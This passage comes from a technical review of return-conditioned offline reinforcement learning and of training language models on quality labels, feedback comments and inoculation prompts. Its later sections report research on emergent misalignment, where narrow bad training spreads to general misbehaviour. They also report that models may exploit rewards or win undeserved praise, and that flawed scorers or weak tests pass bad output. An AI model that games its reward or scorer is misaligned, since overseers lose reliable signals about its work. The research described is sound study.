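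In that game it is obvious which runs show the same behaviour. In a long game it isn't, so the paper's method, ESPER, has to learn the grouping. It works in three phases:

1. One network sorts the runs into groups. A second network tries to predict what the environment will do next, given the group. Training adjusts the groups so that they help to predict the player's actions but don't help to predict the environment. If a group contained only lucky runs, it would help the second network, so training breaks such groups up.
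2. Another network learns the average return of each group.
3. A policy trains in the usual way, with the group's average in place of each run's return.

The team tested ESPER on the gambling game and two harder ones. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20% chance of being unable to play in the rightmost column, and some of the recorded games came from a policy that always played there. Such a policy can win when the opponent fails to block it, but that takes luck. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the agent scored 1 for making a tile worth 128, and the data mixed random play with expert play. The best possible average is 1 in the gambling game and at most 1 in the other two:

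| Task | Return-conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for return-conditioning is doubtful. The paper's table gives 0.8, but its text gives a maximum of 0.2, which would put the method behind CQL instead of ahead of it. ESPER scored higher than both figures. On 2048, training on all five million steps instead of 5% of them did not improve return-conditioning, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested returns.

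Each result comes from three training runs. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of how the environment behaves, and its first phase, in which two networks train against each other, can be unstable. Its performance may also be limited by the policies that produced its data. On 2048, the averages it learned matched those policies' performance levels, which suggests that averaging is mainly useful for identifying the best of them rather than surpassing it.

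### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A good result can mislead because of chance after the action, but also because the recorded player knew something that the network can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the second problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model then trains on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

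The model predicts the expert very well. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has picked a box, it predicts a prize with certainty. When the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random, because it has no information about where the prize is. But in every recording the opened box contained a prize, so the model still predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*, because the model treats its own random choice as evidence about the world.

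The correct treatment is to regard the model's own action as an *intervention*, something that changes what happens next but carries no information about what was already true. Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $o$ for the observed result. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

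The first is right for watching an expert and the second for acting. The second omits the term $P(a \mid \theta)$, which measures how well the hidden fact explains the choice of action, because a model that doesn't know the fact can't base its choice on it.

A second experiment shows that the delusion can persist even when the model loses. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing, the loss is evidence against machine 3 by a factor of three. But if the model treats its own choice as an expert's, that choice counts as evidence for machine 3 by a factor of six. The odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to each other machine, therefore double after a loss. Ortega and colleagues print three 20-round runs with this way of updating,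 and in two of them the model got stuck on a wrong machine. In all three runs that treated actions as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine. Six runs only illustrate the effect, which is explained by the doubling of the odds after a loss.

Ortega and colleagues extend the point to return-conditioning, where the network wrongly treats the target return as evidence about its environment. Suppose the boat course has a channel that is open on half of all days, and local players know which days. They take it when it is open and get the highest scores in the archive. The channel looks the same to the network every day. When an operator asks for a top score, the network infers that the channel is open, because top scores only happened on open days. It then takes the channel every day and runs aground on half of them. The recorded players succeeded through information rather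 than luck, and asking for their scores doesn't give the network that information.

The decision transformer may be especially vulnerable if, as Chen and colleagues suggested, it uses recent actions to infer which policy produced them. At run time those actions are its own, so if it happens to sample one weak move, it could infer that a weak player is choosing the moves and become more likely to make further weak ones. Language models have the same problem, since each word they generate becomes part of the text from which they predict the next.

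The size of this effect depends on what the network observes. If its observations reveal the hidden fact, its own actions give no further information about that fact, and the two formulas agree. The simulated robots are probably close to this case. The effect is largest when experts act on private knowledge and the observations are ambiguous.

Ortega and colleagues' solution requires a live expert who knows the hidden fact. The model acts, and at each step the expert shows what the right action would have been. A fixed archive can't replace the expert, even if it contains every possible sequence. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a day when the hidden fact was different. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem that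 requires assumptions about what the hidden facts might be.

### Repairs that add a value estimate

The most direct way to deal with luck is to learn each action's average return and use it to correct the policy. The critic-guided decision transformer of Wang and colleagues does this with a second network, the *critic*, which learns the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the returns that followed each action in each situation in the recordings. The critic trains directly on those returns instead of passing estimates backward step by step, as value-based methods do.

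The policy then trains on two terms at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \alpha \, w(u) \, u^2, \qquad u = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The first term is ordinary imitation, which penalizes a predicted action $\hat{a}$ that differs from the recorded action $a$. The second penalizes the policy when the critic's estimate for $\hat{a}$ differs from the requested return $R$. The weight $w(u)$ can penalize a shortfall more than an excess, which pushes the policy toward actions whose estimated return exceeds $R$. During training, $\alpha$ rises steadily, so the critic's influence grows.

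On the second small game, this method came close to the best possible score. On the nine locomotion datasets it averaged 82.4, compared with 77.7 for the team's own run of the decision transformer. More than two-thirds of that gain came from a single Hopper dataset. The method also followed requests for lower returns more closely.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the critic may overestimate the value of actions unlike those in the data, and that training on the critic's term alone could steer the policy toward those actions. They keep the imitation term to prevent this. Adding the critic therefore brings back a problem that the plain decision transformer was meant to avoid, and the policy again needs a constraint to keep it near the data.

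*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) introduces Q-Align DT to address a problem with existing conditioned models, which often ignore the target return. On HalfCheetah, these models behaved almost the same way whatever return was requested. Q-Align DT compares the actions that the policy would take under two targets, using a critic to estimate the value of each. Training adds a penalty only if the higher target leads to the lower-valued action. Using only the order of the values makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the size of the critic's estimates.

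This critic does learn by passing estimates backward. Its value for one step is the reward plus its value for the next step, where it assumes that the policy acts as if someone had asked for an extra amount, $\Delta$, on top of the recorded return-to-go. The paper proves that with $\Delta = 0$ the critic measures roughly how well the recorded behaviour does. With $\Delta$ large enough to exceed every return in the data, the procedure becomes Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, restricted to actions that the data contain. Another theorem covers the policy itself. As the requested return grows without limit, the policy approaches

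$$\arg\max_a Q(s, a),$$

the action with the highest estimated value. For high requests, then, Q-Align DT is reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset with a target as its control knob.

Q-Align DT averaged 95.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, where the paper lists 76.2 for the decision transformer and 76.5 for IQL. Its returns also followed the requested ones more closely, missing by 9.0 points on average (as a root mean square), compared with 21.4 for the decision transformer. Two earlier hybrids that push the policy toward high values under every target missed by more than 30, so adding a critic can also leave the target with almost no effect on the return. The results show that value estimates can improve both scores and control, but they don't test whether Q-Align DT solves the problem of luck, because neither the locomotion tasks nor the added maze tasks involve much chance.

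The repairs differ in how much they give up:

| Method | Learned estimate of return | How the estimate affects the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | None | It has none to use |
| ESPER | Average return of runs that show the same behaviour | Only as the label on each recording |
| Critic-guided decision transformer | Average recorded return after each action | Training pushes the policy toward actions that meet or beat the target |
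| Q-Align DT | Return after each action if the policy aims higher afterwards | Training pushes higher targets toward higher-valued actions |

All four methods still learn from a fixed archive, so none of them can discover an exploit by trial and error. But with the two critic-based methods, we can no longer say that nothing in training pushes the policy toward a higher score. Wang and colleagues describe their version as a single step of policy improvement. That step may not be a mild one, since they also cite work suggesting that a single step can sometimes yield the same policy as many.

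ESPER keeps more of the original idea. Its policy learns only to predict recorded actions, and the estimate of return changes only the labels. (Whether choosing a high label is already outcome optimization is discussed later.) But an average over a small group of runs still contains luck. An operator who asks for the highest label will tend to get a group whose average came out too high, and this gets worse as the method divides the archive more finely. Any method that corrects for luck has to estimate an average from limited data, so asking for the highest estimate also selects for overestimates.

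## Asking for more than the best recorded result

Even when players earn every point through skill, an operator can ask for a score that few or no players in the archive reached. The network might still achieve it by combining the good parts of different recordings, or by extending the pattern beyond the scores it has seen, but plain return-conditioning is unreliable at both.

### When good runs are too rare

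Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which only the recorded players' choices are random. In a boat-race version, a race lasts $H$ steps and starts with a choice between two channels. Each right move earns 1 point in the good channel and half a point in the poor one, and the first wrong move ends the scoring. The recorded players made the right move 10% of the time in the good channel and 50% of the time in the poor one.

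Scoring $k$ points takes $k$ right moves in the good channel and $2k$ in the poor one. The probability of that score is therefore proportional to $0.1^k$ in the good channel and $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$ in the poor one, so any score that both channels can produce is more common in the poor one. In a 20-step race, a score of 1 is 2.5 times as likely in the poor channel, a score of 5 about 98 times, and a score of 9 about 3,800 times. A conditioned network reproduces these odds, so each increase in the requested score makes it more likely to pick the poor channel.

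The odds reverse only above $H/2$ points, which nobody can reach by earning half a point per step. The probability of recording a given score above that level is at most

$$0.5 \times 0.1^{H/2}.$$

For a 20-step race, that is about one run in twenty billion. Every two extra steps multiply the number of recordings needed by ten, even though the task is simple and involves no chance.

Value-based methods avoid this problem because they learn from single moves. If the players split evenly between the channels, 100 races would include about five in which someone made the right move in the good channel. Those five show that the move earns a point and leaves the boat free to make it again. From this, the method can infer that repeating the move for the whole race is best.

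Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bound how much a return-conditioned policy loses by learning from $N$ recordings instead of unlimited data. Leaving out constants and the network's own limitations, the loss is at most on the order of

$$\frac{C_f}{\alpha_f}\,H^2\,N^{-1/4}.$$

Here $\alpha_f$ is the smallest fraction of runs that reached the target from any situation, and $C_f$ limits how much more often the conditioned policy visits a situation than the recorded players did. If the target becomes half as common, keeping the same bound takes 16 times as many recordings. The number actually needed may be lower, since the fourth root is not known to be the best possible. Cloning only the best recordings has much the same problem, because the operator may have to discard all but an exponentially small share of the archive.

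A real network might do better by learning from weak runs how to produce strong ones. The team tested this with a point that moves around a plane and scores in a central goal region, and found that weak runs helped only when their scores already indicated the way to the goal. The data were 100 recordings of a random walk that drifted toward the top right. When the reward rose gradually toward the goal, return-conditioning worked well, though not as well as IQL. When the team surrounded the goal with a ring of penalties, most walks that reached the goal lost more in the ring than they gained in the goal, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to score above zero.

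### Joining the good parts of different runs

Suppose one player earns 500 points before a buoy halfway round the course and 100 after it, while another earns 100 before it and 500 after it. Both finish with 600. Joining the first player's opening to the second player's finish, which researchers call *stitching*, would give 1,000.

A value-based method can learn from the second race that 500 points are available from the buoy. It then passes this estimate back to the moves that brought the first player there, so the strong opening gets a value of 1,000 even though nobody scored that much.

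A return-conditioned network has no example of how to start a 1,000-point race. Asking for 600 does not favor the strong opening, because both openings are labeled 600. If the network happens to start well, the run-time loop subtracts the 500 points it has earned, leaving a target of 100 at the buoy, which is the label on the weak finish.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that this failure can persist with unlimited data. To avoid it in their two-step example, the operator would have to request a low score at the start and raise the request halfway through. Even this doesn't help a model that reads the whole history, such as a decision transformer, because no recording that began with a low request ended with a high score.

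A test of this used two sets of recordings from the moving-point task, with a wall added. In the easier set, some runs started at the test position and went up past the region where others turned toward the goal. A small return-conditioned network without memory did almost as well as the value-based methods, while the decision transformer failed completely. The harder set added runs that started at the same position and went right. On this set, the small network did no better than cloning the best runs. Its earlier success had come from following the most common behaviour until it reached a place where the target determined its action. One of the two value-based methods also did poorly on the harder set, so passing estimates backward doesn't guarantee stitching in practice.

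AntMaze is a larger test, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* lists scores of 65.6 for the decision transformer and 87.5 for IQL in the smallest maze. On one dataset from a medium-sized maze, the decision transformer scores 4.3 and IQL scores 71.2. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute such failures to rare returns and the need for stitching, but the benchmark doesn't separate these two causes.

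### Shortest paths from random walks

The best-known evidence to the contrary is a shortest-path demonstration by Chen and colleagues, who trained a transformer on 1,000 random walks of ten steps each through a network of 20 points. Each step lowers the return by 1 until the walker reaches the goal, so a higher return means a shorter path. The model's paths were close to the shortest possible. Most followed a segment that some walker had already taken, but 15.8% were new paths joined from pieces of several walks.

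The team didn't use the ordinary run-time loop here. At each point on the path, the model estimated how likely each remaining path length was, and the program multiplied that estimate by a preference for short paths:

$$P(k) \propto P_{\text{model}}(k) \times (T + 1 - k)^{10},$$

where $k$ is the number of steps to the goal and $T$ is the maximum. With $T = 10$, this favours a two-step path over an eight-step path by a factor of about 59,000 if the model considers them equally likely. The model then chose its next move to fit the selected length.

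This procedure avoids the trap at the buoy. After a strong opening, the model would estimate again what the boat can achieve from there, and could pick the 500-point finish. Even an extreme preference doesn't produce impossible requests, because the model's estimate rules out lengths that never followed that point in its training data. Chen and colleagues left this step out of their other experiments for simplicity, so the main benchmark scores don't show its effect.

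The random walks also made stitching easier. A random walker's next step doesn't depend on how it arrived, so a walker could have taken any joined path of up to ten steps, and a larger archive would eventually include it. The model found such paths before they appeared in the archive, so it needed less data. But a human player who opens well in one style may always finish in that style. If every player with the strong opening finishes weakly, the 1,000-point race will never appear in the archive, however large it gets.

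### Later work on stitching

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, study this harder kind of stitching. They ask whether a policy can travel from a start to a goal when each appears often in the data but the two never appear in the same recording. They prove that when several policies produced the data, such pairs can exist even with unlimited recordings. Standard guarantees for supervised learning don't cover these pairs, because those guarantees assume that test and training cases come from the same distribution.

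Researchers found that the standard D4RL mazes were a poor test, since most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already appeared together in the data. So they built new datasets in which each recorded policy stayed in its own region of a maze, and asked the trained policy to cross between regions. Both the decision transformer and the small network of Emmons and colleagues struggled. Neither ten times as much data (10 million steps) nor more layers improved the decision transformer much.

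Changing the training examples helped more. Suppose one recording shows a move that led to point A, and another passes near A and continues to point B. The method sometimes relabels the move as a step toward B. This improved both networks' results on five of six maze tasks. The team also tried a return-conditioned task with two keys worth 1 point each. Every recorded policy collected only one key, so no recording contained the 2-point return that the team requested. Relabelling improved the small network's results there too. The method needs a way to tell which situations are close enough to join, and a bad measure of closeness could create training examples for impossible journeys.

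A year later, *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about learning from whole runs. It compared methods that pass value estimates backward with *Monte Carlo* methods, which learn values directly from the outcomes of complete runs. In one test, agents trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, the backward-passing method succeeded nearly every time, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, even the backward-passing method never succeeded.

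In another test, agents practised with one of three boxes already in place, then had to move all three. Most Monte Carlo methods did well, and larger networks further narrowed the gap between training and test performance. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to represent related situations in similar ways, which lets them combine experience without an explicit mechanism for doing so.

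That result is hard to reconcile with the finding that extra layers did not help the decision transformer, but the two experiments differ. The box-moving agents learned values instead of imitating recorded actions, and each collected 500 million steps of its own experience. Their test also used only familiar situations, in new combinations with the goal. Larger networks might therefore help return-conditioned imitators stitch in some settings, but neither experiment shows this for a fixed archive.

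### Requests that no recording matches

If no run from a situation earned the requested return, the reweighting formula divides zero by zero. The training data then doesn't specify what the network should do, so its behaviour depends on how it extrapolates from lower returns.

For their main Atari results in 2021, Chen and colleagues asked the decision transformer for about the highest return in the dataset on Breakout and Pong, and about five times the highest on Qbert and Seaquest. The fivefold requests brought no clear benefit. In the earlier Atari table, the decision transformer scored slightly below plain cloning, which receives no target, on Qbert and slightly above it on Seaquest. The Qbert gap is small compared with the variation between runs, and the Seaquest gap is about as large as that variation.

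The raw scores can make the Seaquest result look better than it was. The decision transformer averaged 1,129 points against a target of 1,450, but the two numbers probably use different scales. Otherwise, the best recorded score would be 290 points, a fifth of the target, and plain cloning would have averaged more than three times that, at 969 points.

The team also varied the requested return over a wide range. The achieved return rose with it on every task, and matched it almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. They report that on some games, including Seaquest, they could request returns above the highest in the data, and conclude that the model can sometimes extrapolate. But every method in the main tests played Seaquest far below a professional gamer's level, and it is much easier to exceed weak recorded play than expert play.

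The robot tasks suggest that returns level off near what the data supports. On Hopper and Walker, Chen and colleagues requested expert-level returns even when the recordings came from a medium policy. The decision transformer scored 67.6 and 74.0, about as well as plain cloning, which has no target return and scored 63.9 and 77.3. On HalfCheetah, they got better results by requesting half of expert performance.

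*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* measured this more systematically in 2026 by requesting returns from the bottom to the top of each task's range. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the decision transformer missed its targets by a root-mean-square error of 29.2 points. A policy that ignored the target and always earned 42.6, the decision transformer's usual score there, would have an error of about 30 if the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100. This fits the paper's observation that conditioned models barely respond to the target on HalfCheetah. The error is calculated over the whole range, so it doesn't show how much came from targets above the best recorded run.

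Making the network attend more to the target doesn't solve the problem by itself. The paper also tested RADT, a 2025 design with extra attention layers for this purpose. RADT matched requested returns more closely than the decision transformer on all three Hopper datasets, but on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data its error rose from 30.9 to 50.2. Q-Align DT, which adds a critic, scored 65.3 on HalfCheetah's medium data, compared with 42.6 for the decision transformer and 47.4 for IQL. In further tests on that dataset, training the critic with larger increases above the recorded returns generally raised the score, but the results matched the requested returns slightly less closely. As with the other hybrids, the improvement came from the critic's value estimates and not from the high target alone.

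An imitator can also beat its demonstrators by averaging out their independent errors, as the chess models described earlier did when they played the most probable move. This doesn't require asking for a high return, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the demonstrators share.

### What this means for superhuman output

Return-conditioning can realistically beat the average demonstrator if a fair share of the recordings reached the requested score. Long tasks make this harder. Someone who gets each of 20 decisions right half the time will get all of them right about once in a million attempts, so the operator may have to request a more ordinary score. Some evidence from human data is encouraging. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested several methods on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, and the decision transformer outscored the value-based methods. They explain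 that the demonstrations were already good but covered too few situations for value-based methods to work reliably. With 5,000 expert recordings, the value-based methods caught up.

A model asked to beat the best demonstrator has no complete example to imitate. It could produce a better run by stitching together parts of recorded ones, but plain return-conditioning does this only in favourable cases, and requesting a return higher than any in the data has no dependable effect. Adding value estimates or relabelled examples to the method makes stitching more likely. An agent could also gather the missing runs by acting in the environment.

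Recombination might produce scores that no person would reach, using only moves that people can make. The best play in the two-channel race is to choose the good channel and then repeat a move that players in that channel made 10% of the time. Nobody in a realistic archive would do this for the whole race, but a careful group could, so it isn't "superhuman" in the strongest sense. A result beyond any person or group might require moves that nobody has made, and a request for a higher score gives the network no information about them.

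## Language models trained on text labelled by quality

A language model can learn to produce text of a requested quality, much as the boat-racing network learned to respond to a requested number of points. In the training text, each passage follows a label, a word or marker that records someone's judgment of it. Since 2022, researchers have labelled programs as correct or incorrect, sentences as acceptable or toxic, and web pages by their source. Such labels often make good output more common, but the result depends heavily on who or what assigned them.

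### From a score to a label

Suppose a training archive includes this reply from a cycling forum. A *scorer*, here a program that estimates how likely readers are to find a sentence rude, rates each sentence, and anything above 0.5 gets the label "bad":

| Sentence | Rudeness score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The chain slips because the sprockets are worn. | 0.01 | good |
| Only an idiot would ride it like that. | 0.94 | bad |
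| A new set costs about twenty pounds. | 0.01 | good |

A program puts each label in front of its sentence, and the model trains on the labelled text by ordinary next-word prediction. The model still learns how people insult each other, but it learns to predict insults after the "bad" label.

At run time, an operator gives the model a new question about a bicycle and adds the "good" label, and the model writes the reply. Suppose that 70% of the sentences in similar replies are polite, 20% are openly insulting and 10% are sarcastic, and that the scorer catches every open insult but misses all the sarcasm. Out of 100 such sentences, 80 carry the "good" label, of which 70 are polite and 10 are sarcastic. A model that has learned the archive perfectly will be polite 87.5% of the time, sarcastic 12.5% of the time and never openly insulting. It will therefore be sarcastic more often than the people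 it learned from.

### Early results with programs and toxic text

Programming contests are a good source of labels because automatic tests check every entry. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model on 13,328 contest problems, along with correct and incorrect solutions by human contestants. On the average problem, 27% of the contestants' C++ solutions and 47% of their Python solutions were correct. Above each problem, the team added lines stating its difficulty rating, the type of algorithm it called for, the programming language, and whether the solution was correct. When the model generated new solutions, the correctness line always read "CORRECT SOLUTION".

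The team built up the system one component at a time. This table gives the share of problems that a model with about a billion weights solved before and after they added the correctness step, with ten submissions allowed per problem:

| Programs generated per problem | Without correctness step | With correctness step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 13.7% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 19.3% | 20.2% |
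| 1,000,000 | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The correctness step helped a lot when the model had few attempts, but at a million attempts the difference was within the margin of error. This is probably because AlphaCode also runs its programs on the example tests printed with each problem and discards the failures, about 99% of the total. With enough attempts, that filter can find good programs even if the model rarely writes them. The step also included a second training task, in which the model predicted whether a solution was correct, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the label.

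Contestants don't see a new problem's difficulty rating or algorithm type, so the team filled in both at random for each attempt, with ratings from 800 to 3,500. Adding these two labels lowered the solve rate at 1,000 attempts from 7.7% to 6.8% and made little difference at a million. The algorithm labels influenced what the model wrote. On one problem, it produced 29 correct solutions with the label "number theory" and 9 with "brute force". But supplying the true algorithm types worked no better overall than picking random ones for each attempt (13.3% against 13.5%), which suggests that the labels helped mainly by making the attempts more varied.

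Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a model's own writing in *Quark*. They had GPT-2 continue a large set of prompts and scored the results with Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector. They sorted the continuations into five equal groups by score, gave each group its own label, and trained the model to predict the text from the prompt and label. A KL penalty kept the model close to the original GPT-2. The model then wrote new continuations under the best label, and the cycle repeated.

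The team generated 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts and counted the prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic. The figure was 52.0% for GPT-2, 4.4% for a version trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 3.5% for Quark. On creative-writing prompts, which neither method had trained on, the figures were 61.0%, 4.8% and 1.8%. Quark's text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's, as measured by how well a larger model could predict it. However, Perspective supplied both the training scores and the test scores. When human raters compared continuations of the first set of prompts, they judged each method's text less toxic in 12% of pairs, so Quark's small lead over PPO there may owe more to how Perspective scores text than to a real difference in toxicity. The raters did favour Quark on the creative-writing prompts, by 15% to 8%.

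### Labels from the start of training

AlphaCode and Quark both began with a model that had already learned from unlabelled text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, instead labelled the text from the beginning. They trained small models, with 124 million weights, on 3.3 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and marked each sentence or line of code as good or bad. Labelling at this level worked substantially better than giving each document one label. They call the method *conditional training* and compared it with ordinary pretraining and four other ways to use the same scores:

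- *Filtering* drops documents with a low average score.
- *Unlikelihood training* makes the words in low-scoring passages less probable.
- *Reward-weighted regression* gives high-scoring passages more weight in training.
- *Advantage-weighted regression* does the same after subtracting the score that the model expected.

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. Conditional training also did well at keeping personal details such as email addresses out of the text. Filtering was the strongest alternative, and it beat conditional training at following a style guide for Python code. But filtering reduced general ability more than any other method on the personal details and code style tasks, measured by how far the model's predictions were from those of a much more capable model. The two weighting methods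 improved the scores only slightly, and unlikelihood training worked well only for toxicity.

Conditional training kept most of what ordinary pretraining teaches. The conditionally trained model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model at predicting a passage's last word, but worse at writing working programs. Only filtering matched ordinary pretraining at programming, and only when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

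Labels worked better when they were present from the start of training. The score for personal details, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with labels throughout and 0.0018 with labels in only the second half. Scores were worse still when labels covered only the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better for a model to learn good behaviour from the start than to learn bad behaviour and then try to unlearn it.

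Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested this on a larger scale, with a model of 1.7 billion weights. They inserted a warning tag at 5% of the positions in every harmful passage of the training text. SafeBeam, their method for generating text, keeps several candidate continuations at each step and drops the half after which the model assigns the highest probability to the warning tag. It thus uses what the model learned about the tag to detect harmful text, without a "good" label in the prompt.

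They measured how often harmful requests succeeded after safety training and then a round of harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, which often weakens safety training. They added the interventions one at a time:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
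| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tags | about 8% |

Removing the harmful text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model which has never seen harmful content can't learn how to respond to it. The same reasoning favours labelling over filtering, because labelling keeps the bad examples. Adding warning tags only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%, which supports the finding of Korbak and colleagues that early labels work better. However, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that it was best to introduce the interventions from the start if the model generated text with SafeBeam, but in the middle of pretraining if it generated text normally.

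Labels that don't rate quality can also improve what a model learns. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each web page's source, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out. A 1.6-billion-weight model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 55.7% for ordinary training, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. These results come from single training runs, but the gain recurred across four model sizes and three collections of text.

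Their model also responded to sources named in the prompt. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site, 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address. It also did better on knowledge questions after an address the team had invented, factquizmaster.com. The model couldn't have memorized the contents of a site that doesn't exist, so it must have learned something about what addresses mean.

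*Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels, such as a full URL or a finely graded quality score, noticeably sped up training, and that combining the two gave no further speedup. Conditional training still succeeded with a simple good-or-bad label, which can be useful for choosing between kinds of text even if it doesn't help the model learn faster.

Models can also come to depend on labels. Gao and colleagues trained one model with addresses throughout. When they tested it without addresses on a set of hard science questions, it scored 28.8%, compared with 42.7% for a model trained the ordinary way. To avoid this, their method ends training with unlabelled text. In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can make a model worse at working out what kind of text it is reading from a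 short passage alone.

### Feedback in words

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, label each answer with a written comment instead of a score, because a single score can hide important differences. They point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both earn a 0.8. In their method, a model answers a set of questions, a person or another model comments on each answer, and the first model learns to predict the answer from the question and the comment. At run time, the user supplies the comment they would like the answer to receive, such as that the code is correct, efficient and compact.

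Write $x$ for the question, $o$ for the answer and $c^+$ for praise. With perfect training, the model's answers follow

$$\pi(o \mid x, c^+) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\,p(c^+ \mid x, o),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. This is the reweighting formula from return-conditioning, with praise in place of a high return. Luo and colleagues describe the approach as an alternative to reward optimization, but they also prove that this policy is the one that maximizes the log-probability of praise minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

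After this first stage, the model answers new questions with praise as the requested feedback, then trains on fresh comments. Luo and colleagues report that in pilot experiments the method matched or beat two strong alternatives, GRPO (a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm) and fine-tuning a model on only its accepted answers. They also argue that the method avoids the risk of a model exploiting its reward. That seems too strong, since an answer can win a commenter's praise without deserving it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that models trained to revise their answers after criticism may learn to follow a critique even when it is wrong.

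### Naming a bad behaviour and then leaving the name out

Developers can also label only the unwanted behaviour and use no label at run time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics questions, all written in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn to write in capitals but not in Spanish, so they began each training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction and asked other kinds of questions, the model almost always answered in English, and often in capitals.

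Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. The model already knows how to follow such an instruction, so training on the Spanish answers creates little pressure to change its default behaviour. The method therefore relies on the model's default already being good. None of the training examples above showed it how to answer without the instruction.

A second experiment did include such examples. Half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and a model trained on them without any instruction answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the team put the instruction before only the Spanish answers, the model reliably answered in French when the instruction was absent.

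The more important use is against *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the training examples in three datasets that cause this. When run without that sentence, the trained models showed far less general misbehaviour than models trained on the unlabelled data, and the team describes the reduction as almost complete. The models trained with the sentence still had the narrow habit.

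The wording matters because the label has to bring out the behaviour it names. An instruction that resembled a working one but didn't mention errors in the code had no protective effect. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training left less of it afterwards. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to draw out the behaviour often fail to do so at all, possibly because models trained to be safe refuse to comply, so it may be harder to find a working label for a safer model.

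### What a label can select

As with returns, conditioning on a label can raise the probability only of outputs to which the model already gives some probability, and only by a limited factor. If 27% of the recorded solutions to a contest problem are correct, conditioning on "correct" can make any given program at most 3.7 times as probable. The model must also be able to tell which programs are likely to be correct. If a new problem is so hard that the model can't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, the label doesn't make right solutions more likely. Similarly, the label "brilliant" doesn't make brilliant work more likely in a field where the scorer can't distinguish it from competent work.

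A flawed scorer teaches its flaws, as with the sarcasm in the cycling forum. Korbak and colleagues tested each model with the scorer that had labelled its training data, so their thirteenfold drop in toxicity doesn't count anything the scorer missed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective is imperfect and reflects some social biases. Even a contest's tests can be poor judges. When Li and colleagues examined 50 AlphaCode programs that had passed the tests in an early version of their dataset, 62% were wrong. Extra tests cut this to 4%, although 46% were still either wrong or too slow. Human contestants probably slip through less often than a system that can make a million attempts at each problem, but labels from the weaker tests would still have marked some bad programs as correct. (How much harm a flawed score does under stronger conditioning is a question for later.)

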